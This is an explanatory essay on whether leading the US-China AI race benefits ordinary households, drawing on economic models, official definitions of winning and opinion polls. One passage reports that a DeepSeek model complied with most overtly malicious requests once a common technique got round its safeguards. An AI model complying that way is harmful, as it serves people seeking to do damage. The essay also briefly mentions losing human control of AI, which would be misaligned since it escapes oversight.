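# What winning a technological race means, and whether ordinary citizens gain from it

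## From a national lead to a household's welfare

In a technological race, states or firms speed up work on a technology because they expect an advantage from being ahead of a rival. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight set off such races during the Cold War, and artificial intelligence (AI) has set off another, chiefly between the United States and China. The technologies are usually transformative, meaning that people expect them to change an economy or the balance of military power as much as steam power or electricity did. Governments commonly promise that winning will bring prosperity and safety, as the American government did in its AI Action Plan of 2025.

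A country can win a technological race without making most of its people better off. Living standards can also rise in a country that loses, because its firms buy or copy what the winner made.

### Races with and without a finish line

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the observation that a race requires at least two competitors trying to win, along with the charge that the US-China race began as a fiction promoted mainly in the West. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count an actor as racing when the wish to reach artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) before others mainly drives its decisions about AI. On their definition of racing, a government that drops a safety rule because its rival has no such rule is probably racing, while one that spends heavily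 on AI because it wants better hospitals is not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also require a race to have a clearly defined end state, and remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race. For AI, they identify that end state as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

How much a race is worth depends heavily on whether it has such an end. If it does, the first to reach it wins the prize (whatever the winner obtains and the loser does not) and may keep it for good. In an open-ended rivalry, the leader benefits only while it stays ahead. Suppose a lead is worth $50 billion a year to a country and costs $200 billion to obtain. The country loses $150 billion if its rival catches up after one year, but if the rival needs ten years, it gains $300 billion, less whatever it spent on staying in front.

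Several writers doubt that the AI race has a finish line, as the space race did with the Moon landing. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman expects constant racing with no winner. He compares the best AI models to cars that go from 300 to 500 miles an hour, a difference that matters to hardly anyone but racing drivers. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it into submission.

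The contrary argument depends on AI that improves AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but take seriously the possibility of a feedback loop in which each generation of systems helps to build a better one. They think its early stages may already be visible in AI engineering. If the loop ran fast enough, a lead of months could become a decisive strategic advantage. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would need exponential returns, and that hardware and electricity would probably hold the leader back. Much of the case for racing depends on which forecast is right.

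The United States and China may also be in more than one race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including a race to innovate and a race to put AI to work in the economy. They see a narrow American lead in the race for AGI and a much less secure position elsewhere.

### Gaining on a rival and becoming poorer

A country makes an absolute gain when it improves on its own earlier position, and a relative gain when it improves its position compared with a rival's. In two invented countries, Northland and Southland, every household starts with $100,000 a year. Northland's new technology raises output to $104,000 per household, but the country spends $10,000 of that on the race, which leaves $94,000. Southland gets no increase in output and spends $15,000, which leaves $85,000. Northland has won the race and leads by $9,000 per household,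 but its households are $6,000 poorer than when they started. Had both countries developed the technology at an ordinary pace and traded in it, Northland might have reached $105,000 and Southland $110,000. Northland's households would then have been better off, even though their country was behind.

Security is the usual reason for preferring the poorer outcome. The Open University's *China and the USA* describes the realist view of international relations, which holds that states must protect themselves and so watch for any decline in their relative position. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, argued that even large gains for both sides will not bring cooperation while each fears how the other will use its new strength. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* notes that wealth spent on military technology because of this fear cannot also go to schools or health care.

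How much a country should care about its rank depends on its circumstances. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a game-theoretic model to link states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. If a richer Southland could and would use its wealth to coerce Northland, Northland's households might sensibly accept $94,000 to stay safe. If Southland posed no threat, they would have given up $11,000 each only to rank higher.

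### Whose income

Real households, unlike Northland's, are not all alike. The ordinary citizen here is someone in a household near the middle of the income distribution who lives mainly on wages and owns few shares. National income is a poor guide to how well that person is doing, because it can rise through population growth alone. Average income adjusts for population but not for how income is distributed. Median income, the level that half of households exceed, is the best guide of the three.

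In a hypothetical country of five households with incomes of $30,000, $50,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $280,000, the average income is $100,000 and the median is $60,000. If a technology boom adds $52,000 to the top income while the middle household loses $2,000, national income and average income both rise by 10 percent, but the median falls to $58,000.

News reports often describe median income as average income. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) put American median household income at $87,460 in 2025, and WVIA's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026) presented the same figure as the income of the average family.

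American productivity rose 37.3 percent between 1979 and 2003, while the median real wage rose 11.7 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI). Median household income has grown by about 56 percent since 1967, and income at the 90th percentile, the level that one household in ten exceeds, by about 121 percent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. household income reaches a record high, but gains were uneven* (2026). The choice of period matters, though. BEA (2026), the agency that compiles the US national accounts, found that from 2000 to 2024 the incomes of poorer households grew faster, on average, than those of richer ones, although the top tenth also beat the overall average. The United States was a leader in computing throughout these decades, so a national lead seems compatible with either pattern.

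### Four steps from a lead to a household

For a promise of shared victory to come true, four things have to happen:

1. The country gains a real lead, and the lead lasts.
2. The lead brings national advantage, meaning superiority over rivals in income, military power, market share or influence over rules.
3. That advantage is worth more than the race costs.
4. What remains reaches ordinary households.

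The promise that a national lead will benefit households fails if any of the four steps fails. If each step is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four succeed is about 41 percent.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through an economy or between countries, gradually reduces leads. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, the first "reasoning" model from the American company OpenAI, which came out in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. By contrast, leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. A rival can't catch up in these technologies just by copying an idea from a paper or a product, because it also has to rebuild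 the factory, its suppliers and the skills of its workers.

A lasting lead must then produce a national advantage. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates of racing expect AGI to automate most labour, growth and research to accelerate, and economic superiority to become military superiority. Each step is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. Furman thinks that having the very best system matters a great deal for cybersecurity and espionage, where the second best may not work at all, but much less for the wider economy, which depends on how people use AI in their jobs.

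The advantage has to be weighed against the money and talent the race draws from other work, and against its risks. Rendall and colleagues name three: the rival might overtake, the race might trigger a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. Advocates of racing rightly compare all this with a world in which the rival wins. If an authoritarian state would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, preventing that is one of the benefits of winning, and a race could be worth running even if it made nobody richer. This argument holds only if the rival's lead would last, would give it power over others, and would lead it to use that power in ways that hurt households abroad.

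A nation can profit from a technological race even if its middle-income households do not. The difference depends on what economists call incidence, which is who finally bears a cost or receives a benefit, regardless of who first pays or is paid. Let *A* be the value of the advantage and *C* the cost of the race, and let *a* and *c* be the shares of each that fall to middle-income households. The nation gains when *A* > *C*, but those households gain only when *aA* > *cC*. If the advantage is worth $200 billion and the race costs $100 billion, the nation gains $100 billion. But if middle-income households receive 5 percent of the advantage and bear 15 percent of the cost, they lose $5 billion.

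### Five channels

**Wages.** A chipmaker that wins foreign orders needs more technicians and has to pay more to hire them, and other local employers must match the offer. This raises wages most when workers are scarce. DeLong (2026), in *When Median Take-Home Pay Packets Only Rise Once a Generation*, relays an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who finds that American median wages stagnated from 1973 to 1995 and from 2000 to 2014, and grew in bursts when the economy was near full employment. A leading industry that employs few people, or whose product replaces workers, may not raise wages much.

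Households can gain from a technology through lower prices. If software reads X-rays at a tenth of the old cost and competition makes clinics cut their charges, patients gain even if their incomes don't rise. Their gain is an increase in what economists call consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond the price they pay. Foreign patients can benefit in the same way.

**Ownership of shares.** Furman names share ownership as one of the two things affected by the location of the frontier, meaning the most capable systems in existence. When technology shares rise by 20 percent, a household with $20,000 of them in a pension gains $4,000, and one with $2 million gains $400,000.

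A government can tax the profits of a leading firm and spend the money on food aid or health insurance. Income statistics capture only part of this spending. KSL's *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (2026) explains that the Census income measure counts cash benefits but leaves out food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Political choices can affect household income more than years of growth do. Median income after tax was still lower in 2025 than in 2020 and 2021, when pandemic payments and larger tax credits raised it.

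**Physical security.** Better air defences can stop a missile that would have hit a town. Income figures don't include this benefit, but people share it far more evenly than stock market gains. For a household without investments, it may be the strongest reason to want a national lead. But racing also endangers people if it makes war more likely.

### The technology and the lead

Much of what people hope to gain from winning would come from the technology itself, whoever led. In *A Pebble in the AI Race*, Walsh (2020) distinguishes the race to build AI, in which only the first get the credit, from the race to apply it, which the whole planet can win. He compares AI to electricity. Edison, Westinghouse and their companies took the early patents and many of the early profits, but people everywhere now benefit. Economists call such a benefit a spillover when it reaches people or firms who did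 not pay for the research or investment behind it.

Suppose a household would have $60,000 without a new technology, $66,000 if a rival country led in it and $67,000 if its own country did. The technology would be worth $6,000 to the household even if the rival led, and a national lead would add $1,000. A politician who credits the lead with the whole $7,000 overstates its value sevenfold. But if the rival kept the technology to itself, the $66,000 would fall towards $60,000, and the lead would account for nearly all of the $7,000 gain. A race may also bring the technology forward by some years, which would benefit households in both countries, whichever won.

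Different parts of the argument rest on different kinds of evidence. Official statements and polls record what leaders promise and what voters want, but not whether the promises are true. Formal models show what follows from given assumptions about rivals and risk. Economists can use trade theory and national accounts to estimate roughly how much a rival's growth changes incomes at home. Histories of earlier races trace the whole path from a national lead to household welfare over decades, but they cannot show how the same country would have fared without the race. Natural experiments, in which some places or firms received research money and others did not for reasons unrelated to their prospects, come closest to isolating cause and effect, but they measure the effect of spending rather than of winning. Past wars and oil booms provide evidence on the last step because they show when rulers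 share a windfall and when they keep it.

Current data on AI are the most direct evidence but the hardest to interpret. CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* (2026) reports that real median household income rose 19 percent between 2013 and 2019 but about 2.5 percent between 2019 and 2025. AI advanced greatly in the later period, led by American companies, but those years also included a pandemic and a surge in prices.

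## What governments, companies, critics and the public mean by winning

GZERO Media quotes Donald Trump as saying of the AI race that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Vladimir Putin as predicting that whoever masters AI will rule the world. Neither remark defines winning. American officials, companies and senators have been more specific, using at least six definitions between them. These differ in what would count as victory, how long it would last and who would benefit, so a country can win by one definition while losing by another.

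### The best model and the largest ecosystem

In the simplest sense, winning means having the most capable AI model. Heather West, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that people judge this contest by benchmark tests and by which models the market adopts. American models lead on most measures, and she estimates that Chinese models are four to eight months behind. With a lead that short, the leading company has to outdo its rivals again with every release. Its owners and staff profit first. Households in its home country can use the best model once it goes on sale, but customers in most other countries usually can too.

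The American government's official definition is broader. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". That claim includes no measure of success, but Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses the American "tech stack" and loses if 80 percent uses the Chinese one. The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

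A lead in market share could outlast a lead in models. Suppose a foreign health ministry builds its records system around American chips and cloud services. Its engineers learn those tools and its next purchases have to be compatible with them, so it keeps paying American suppliers even if a slightly better Chinese model appears. The White House wants to encourage such purchases. According to CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, the plan has the Commerce Department gather industry proposals for export packages of hardware, models, software and applications. The revenue would go first to the exporters.

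West thinks China is winning the contest for users abroad. Its models are cheaper and do most tasks about as well, and customers can run them on their own machines, so a new American export control can't cut off their access. Businesses still use these downloadable models less than the closed American ones, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Even so, the United States could plausibly lead in model quality while trailing in adoption.

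### Military superiority and the fear of an authoritarian lead

Military superiority is purely relative. Arbel and Tokson quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment between humans and AI. The White House wants the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far the security agencies of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools, according to the full text of its plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

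Adoption is only a rough proxy for strength, and nobody can be sure who is ahead unless there is a war. It is also unclear how long a lead would last. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new AI capability within weeks of obtaining it. That speed would help the leader at first, but it would also help the rival once it had a similar model. Contractors would receive the money, while everyone the armed forces protect would share any added safety.

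Vice President JD Vance has described winning in terms of what it would prevent. He warned that if America paused to work on safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028 that reflect a similar fear. In the one it hopes for, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and made it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use that time to write the rules for AI. In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, sells cheap systems across poorer countries and gains more access to critical infrastructure abroad.

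The fear rests on the claim that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. AI could do much of that work instead. Keeping an authoritarian state behind would therefore protect anyone it might otherwise coerce. But the danger has no obvious end date. The lead would have to last as long as the dictatorship, unless the rules written during the lead still held after it ended.

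Anthropic also argues that a large lead makes it easier to be cautious. In a close race, labs feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. The company thinks Chinese labs currently take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique was used to get round its safeguards, against 8 percent for American models. This is a serious argument for wanting a lead, but it assumes that the leader will use the lead to improve safety. An American lab that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American lab, so it could still feel pressure to rush.

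Anthropic has a commercial interest in this definition. It sells frontier models, and the measures it recommends would restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips and their ability to copy its products, while promoting American AI abroad.

### Use and opportunity at home

Some people measure victory by how widely and how well a country uses AI. The White House partly agrees. On its web page for the plan, it calls for the most powerful systems but adds that growth, jobs and scientific advances ultimately come from how technology is used. In the plan, officials wrote that the bottleneck now is slow adoption by large, established organisations, and they singled out health care.

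The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who would replace "winning the AI race" with winning "the AI future". He thinks that for the United States this means building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies and workers can use AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has used the history of earlier technologies to make a related case for diffusion. Kahl and Mitre think the United States does well in software but has fallen behind in physical industry, where China installs more robots than any other country and runs "dark factories" that need no human workers.

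This kind of victory would be measured by the share of firms and workers who use AI and by how it affects their output. Users, such as a nurse who spends less time on paperwork, would be among the first to benefit. The gains could last as long as people kept using the technology, whoever invented it. As in Walsh's race to apply AI, every country could win, because an American hospital gains nothing when Chinese hospitals are slow to adopt it.

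Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, writes in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that if there is a race, its finish line "must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". One could check this against the wages and employment of people on middle incomes. Whether the gains lasted would depend more on taxes, schools and labour markets than on China.

Kelly's definition of winning suits the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which his office announced in September in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The bill would require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in workers, and would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities.

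Gina Raimondo, a former Commerce Secretary, supports the bill for a slightly different reason. Kelly's office quotes her in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) as saying that the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition". In this remark she presents workers' prosperity as a means to winning, whereas Kelly treats it as the victory itself. A government that saw it only as a means could drop it if it found a faster way to win.

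Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, shares Democrats' concern about who gains. In a speech printed in City Journal's *America and the AI Revolution*, he calls the contest with China existential and insists that the wealthy must not capture all the gains. But of the six definitions, only Kelly's makes the prosperity of ordinary citizens part of winning.

### China's stated aims

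In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that document. Anthropic describes China's later "AI+" initiative as prioritising the use of AI in the economy and the state, with an emphasis on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Kahl and Mitre add that Beijing sees automation as an answer to China's ageing workforce.

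Beijing also presents itself as the target of other countries' racing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated worldwide slowdown in the most advanced AI, but he also wanted democracies to hold as large a lead as possible and the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that fearmongering, confrontation and unfair competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek article that relays the Guardian's reporting. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a core capability of national sovereignty and suspects that calls for a slowdown are an attempt to make America's advantage permanent. The same week, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents,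 cyberattacks and possible self-improving systems.

China has declared securing its sovereignty, raising its income and leading the world as aims or interests. Only the last requires coming first. Transformer argues that the American story of a race may misrepresent China's priorities. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. Spending on that scale is consistent with a race, but also with an industrial policy that China would pursue even if the United States had no AI companies. Official statements from Beijing and Washington don't settle which it is.

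### A lead without a finish line

Anthropic wants America to stay ahead, but it agrees with critics of the race that there is no finish line. It disagrees with them about how much a temporary lead is worth.

Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is worth little, because knowledge about AI spreads to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models openly, DeepSeek built on them, and Meta then reportedly assigned engineers to work out DeepSeek's methods. Developers can also copy covertly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says it has documented campaigns of this kind by three Chinese companies, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could take more, since AI companies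 protect their data centres less well than governments protect nuclear secrets. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too. Furman told the Harvard Gazette that American labs will also learn from Chinese discoveries.

Customers are also hard to keep. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, which made it hard for rivals to attract them. But Furman notes that he can use Claude while someone else uses ChatGPT, and that switching is so far fairly easy. If switching stays easy, the company with the best model can't charge much more than the company with the second best. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments both for and against a lasting advantage emerging. The foreign health ministry would find it harder to replace its data centres than its chatbot, so the objection weakens the case for leading in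 models more than the case for supplying the rest of the stack.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year before China, and China, now knowing that AGI was possible, declared an emergency and started to catch up. The United States could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, seek United Nations approval for air strikes on China, license the technology to Beijing, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent. Gwern expects governments to choose some easier stopgap over any lasting solution, and thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no real bomb programme.

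Even the passive option has some value. National income would be almost 8 percent higher after a year of 10 percent growth than after a year of 2 percent growth, and China's catching up would not by itself erase that gain. But Americans might have had much of the same growth a year or two later if China had been first and had sold access to its AGI.

Anthropic would answer Gwern that a lead provides time for specific jobs. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to the model, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those repairs last even if a rival lab catches up. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break further into American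 infrastructure. Furman accepts that it matters who is ahead in cybersecurity and military AI. Ordinary people do benefit here, because everyone who uses Firefox gets the repairs, whatever country they live in.

Anthropic thinks the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would favour whoever leads in compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, because a lab with more of it can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms. Formal models of a decisive advantage depend heavily on how strong that feedback is. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to scale have been log-linear, which means that developers must multiply their resources for each equal step in performance. If one step takes ten times the compute, two steps take a hundred times. China may have the advantage in electricity. The White House says on its web page that American energy capacity has stagnated since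 the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

Arbel and Tokson don't expect leads in AI to last as long as those in stealth aircraft and chip-making machines, because ideas are easier to copy than factories. Anthropic replies that AI can't be separated from the chips it runs on. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of processing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In its view, Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models, and better government policy could stop much of this. Furman doubts that, and thinks a country may at best protect a small lead.

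OpenAI's o1 poses a problem for Anthropic's position. According to Arbel and Tokson, it revealed a breakthrough in algorithms and so shifted part of the contest to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate with fewer chips. The lead in chips also isn't purely American. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the lithography machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, and much of the manufacturing is done in Taiwan and South Korea. Some of the profits from that lead go to those countries.

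Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute thinks the value of being first depends on the kind of conflict a country is in. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb before the United States did. It is less clear that coming second or third mattered as much in the Cold War. Leaders who compare AI with the bomb are therefore also judging how close they are to war, and that judgement can help create the danger. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country sees the other's spending as aggressive and responds by spending more, until the race its promoters described becomes real.

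### Who gains from talk of a race

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that America must win "the AI war". Research cited by Transformer traces such appeals back several years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI and Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received one for $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in a 2024 essay for a trillion-dollar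 programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. He then founded a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

This record shows that people who promoted the race profited from policies justified by it. It doesn't prove that their speeches won them the contracts, or that they were wrong about China. A person can sincerely believe in a threat and also profit from the response to it. Furman describes the argument that China makes a slowdown impossible as partly sincere and partly a convenient rationalisation.

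Companies got much of what they wanted from the Action Plan. CSET found that the plan incorporated many recommendations from the more than 10,000 responses to the government's request for ideas. Its proposal to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI rules closely matched what several major companies had asked for. But the plan left out immigration, which many respondents, including Google, had stressed as important for keeping a lead in talent. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the head of the software company Box praised the plan's mission to win the race by "removing roadblocks".

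Money also links the researchers who study the race. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and the research organisation RAND, and Transformer reports that both helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of slowing China's progress. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. Critics also have positions to defend. Arbel and Tokson want governments to regulate AI by weighing costs and benefits, as they do other technologies, and that is easier to argue if the race is an illusion.

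### What Americans want, and what they expect for themselves

Most Americans would like their country to be ahead in AI, but how strongly they appear to feel depends on the question. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interprets the 72 percent who chose 6 or more as a resounding yes to the idea that America must win.

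Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found overall support close to RAND's figure. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. The 43 percent looks much lower than RAND's figure mostly because it leaves out people who answered "somewhat important." The share giving one of Pew's top two answers varied widely by age, from 26 percent of people under 30 to 56 percent of those aged 65 or over.

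Questions about importance don't require a trade-off, but four other polls asked people to choose between caution and speed. The Axios Harris poll appears in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), and Gallup's appears in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The other two, which mentioned China, appear in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), by Swartz, who writes for the polling firm Change Research.

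| Poll | Reported by | Respondents | What caution might cost | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | The Daily Beast | US public | Slower progress | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Vigers and Lall | US adults | Slower development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
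| Change Research, April 2026 | Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority | Less than half |

Mentioning China seems to make little difference to support for caution. Support was about as high in the Fox News poll, which named China, as in the Axios Harris poll, which named no rival. The comparison is loose, because one poll asked about the country's approach and the other about how businesses should behave. To measure the effect properly, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the same question. Still, four polls with different wording all found a majority for caution. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Transformer lists among the influences on Biden's strategy of staying ahead of China, so Gallup's result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's dislike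 of competition.

In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent said the United States was. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15 percent were confident the country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. A belief that America is safely ahead therefore does not seem to be why people favour caution.

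CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, in which respondents tended to want AI development slowed but not stopped, while most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These goals are compatible if both countries slow down, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and still lead.

In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. That lower figure is more striking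 because respondents could have rated every goal highly.

Few Americans expect AI to make them better off. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 14 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs over the next ten years and 38 percent expected a negative one. Only 19 percent expected a positive effect on the economy, but 57 percent expected one on medical research. Change Research found in February 2026 that 70 percent of voters expected AI to change their lives within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

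Many people also doubt that the gains will be shared widely. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 44 percent of voters expected AI to increase income inequality over five years, and 20 percent expected AI to reduce it. TechEquity, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, surveyed more than 1,400 Californians in 2025, and 59 percent thought AI would mostly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited by It*.

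These questions concern AI in general, not the value of leading in it. Fox News came closer to asking about that value in an April 2026 poll, which covered the nation's position and people's own lives separately. Among voters, 38 percent said AI helps American competitiveness and 32 percent said it hurts. When asked about their own lives, 26 percent said AI helps, 30 percent said it hurts and 43 percent said it makes no difference.

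## Models and simulation games: what a race costs its participants

A government in a technological race has to spend money before it knows whether it will win, and it cannot recover that money if it loses. Economists model this situation as an all-pay contest, in which every participant pays and only one gets the prize.

### Everyone pays and one wins

Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 100. Each secretly chooses how much to spend, the bigger spender wins, and neither gets its money back. Neither state can settle on a fixed sum, because if it always spent 60, its rival would spend 61 and win. The two would outbid each other until each was spending nearly 100 and winning would gain almost nothing. One of them would then do better to spend nothing, and the other could win with 1.

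Each state therefore has to be unpredictable. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that two equal rivals have only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone. Each state picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and the value of the prize equally likely. If the prize is worth 100, a state that spends 30 against such a rival wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings are 30, exactly what it spent. The same holds for any other amount up to 100. On average, each state spends 50, wins half the time and nets zero, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

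Losing can be worse than going without the prize. If the loser also suffers a loss of 50, perhaps because the winner coerces it, the gap between winning and losing grows to 150. Each state now spreads its spending between 0 and 150 and spends 75 on average. An even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50 is worth 25, so after subtracting its spending, each state expects to lose 50. Neither does better by dropping out alone, because it would then lose 50 for certain. If both agreed not to race, each would end up at zero, which is 50 better. But once one state has stopped spending, the other can take the whole prize by spending 1, so each needs a way to check that the other is keeping to the agreement.

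A state can expect a profit if its stake is clearly larger than its rival's, either because it values the prize more or because it turns money into progress more efficiently. With stakes of 100 and 60, the formulas from Baye and colleagues imply that the stronger state wins 70 percent of the time, spends 30 on average and nets 40 on average. The weaker state gains nothing on average, and 40 percent of the time it doesn't compete at all. This supports the kind of chip controls that Anthropic recommends, since handicapping a rival reduces what the leader has to spend. It also means that a race between close rivals wastes the most.

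These figures are for whole countries. Suppose ordinary citizens receive a share *s* of the prize and bear a share *c* of the cost. In the even contest for 100, with no extra loss for the loser, their expected net gain is 50(*s* − *c*). If *s* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.8, they lose 20 on average and the rest of the country gains 20, so the state breaks even but the race moves money away from ordinary citizens. In the stronger state of the unequal contest, the same shares would leave ordinary citizens with 4 of the national gain of 40.

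Fear of defeat does not necessarily make racing worthwhile for ordinary citizens. Suppose the shares are the same and ordinary citizens bear all of the loser's loss of 50. They then expect to lose 65 if their state races and 50 if it drops out. Their government, which counts gains and losses for the whole country, is indifferent between the two. Racing would be better for ordinary citizens only if they would lose more than 200 from defeat, twice the value of the prize, as they might if conquered. The threshold is that high because fear of a worse defeat also makes both states spend more.

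### When the race produces something useful

Spending in the all-pay contest only decides who wins. Some real prizes are similar, such as being the world's leading AI power. Only one country can hold that title, and nobody outside the contest is better off because it does. A new vaccine, by contrast, helps people who took no part in the race to make it.

Economists have used models of patent races to ask whether competition to be first brings too much research or too little. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury described firms that each pay for a chance at a discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. With more rivals, each firm invests less, but the discovery tends to come sooner. If the reward is as large as the discovery's value to society, firms invest too much, because each ignores the harm its own success does to the others' chances. In *Industrial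 Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found that an industry can spend more on research than is best for society and still make less progress, because firms duplicate one another's work.

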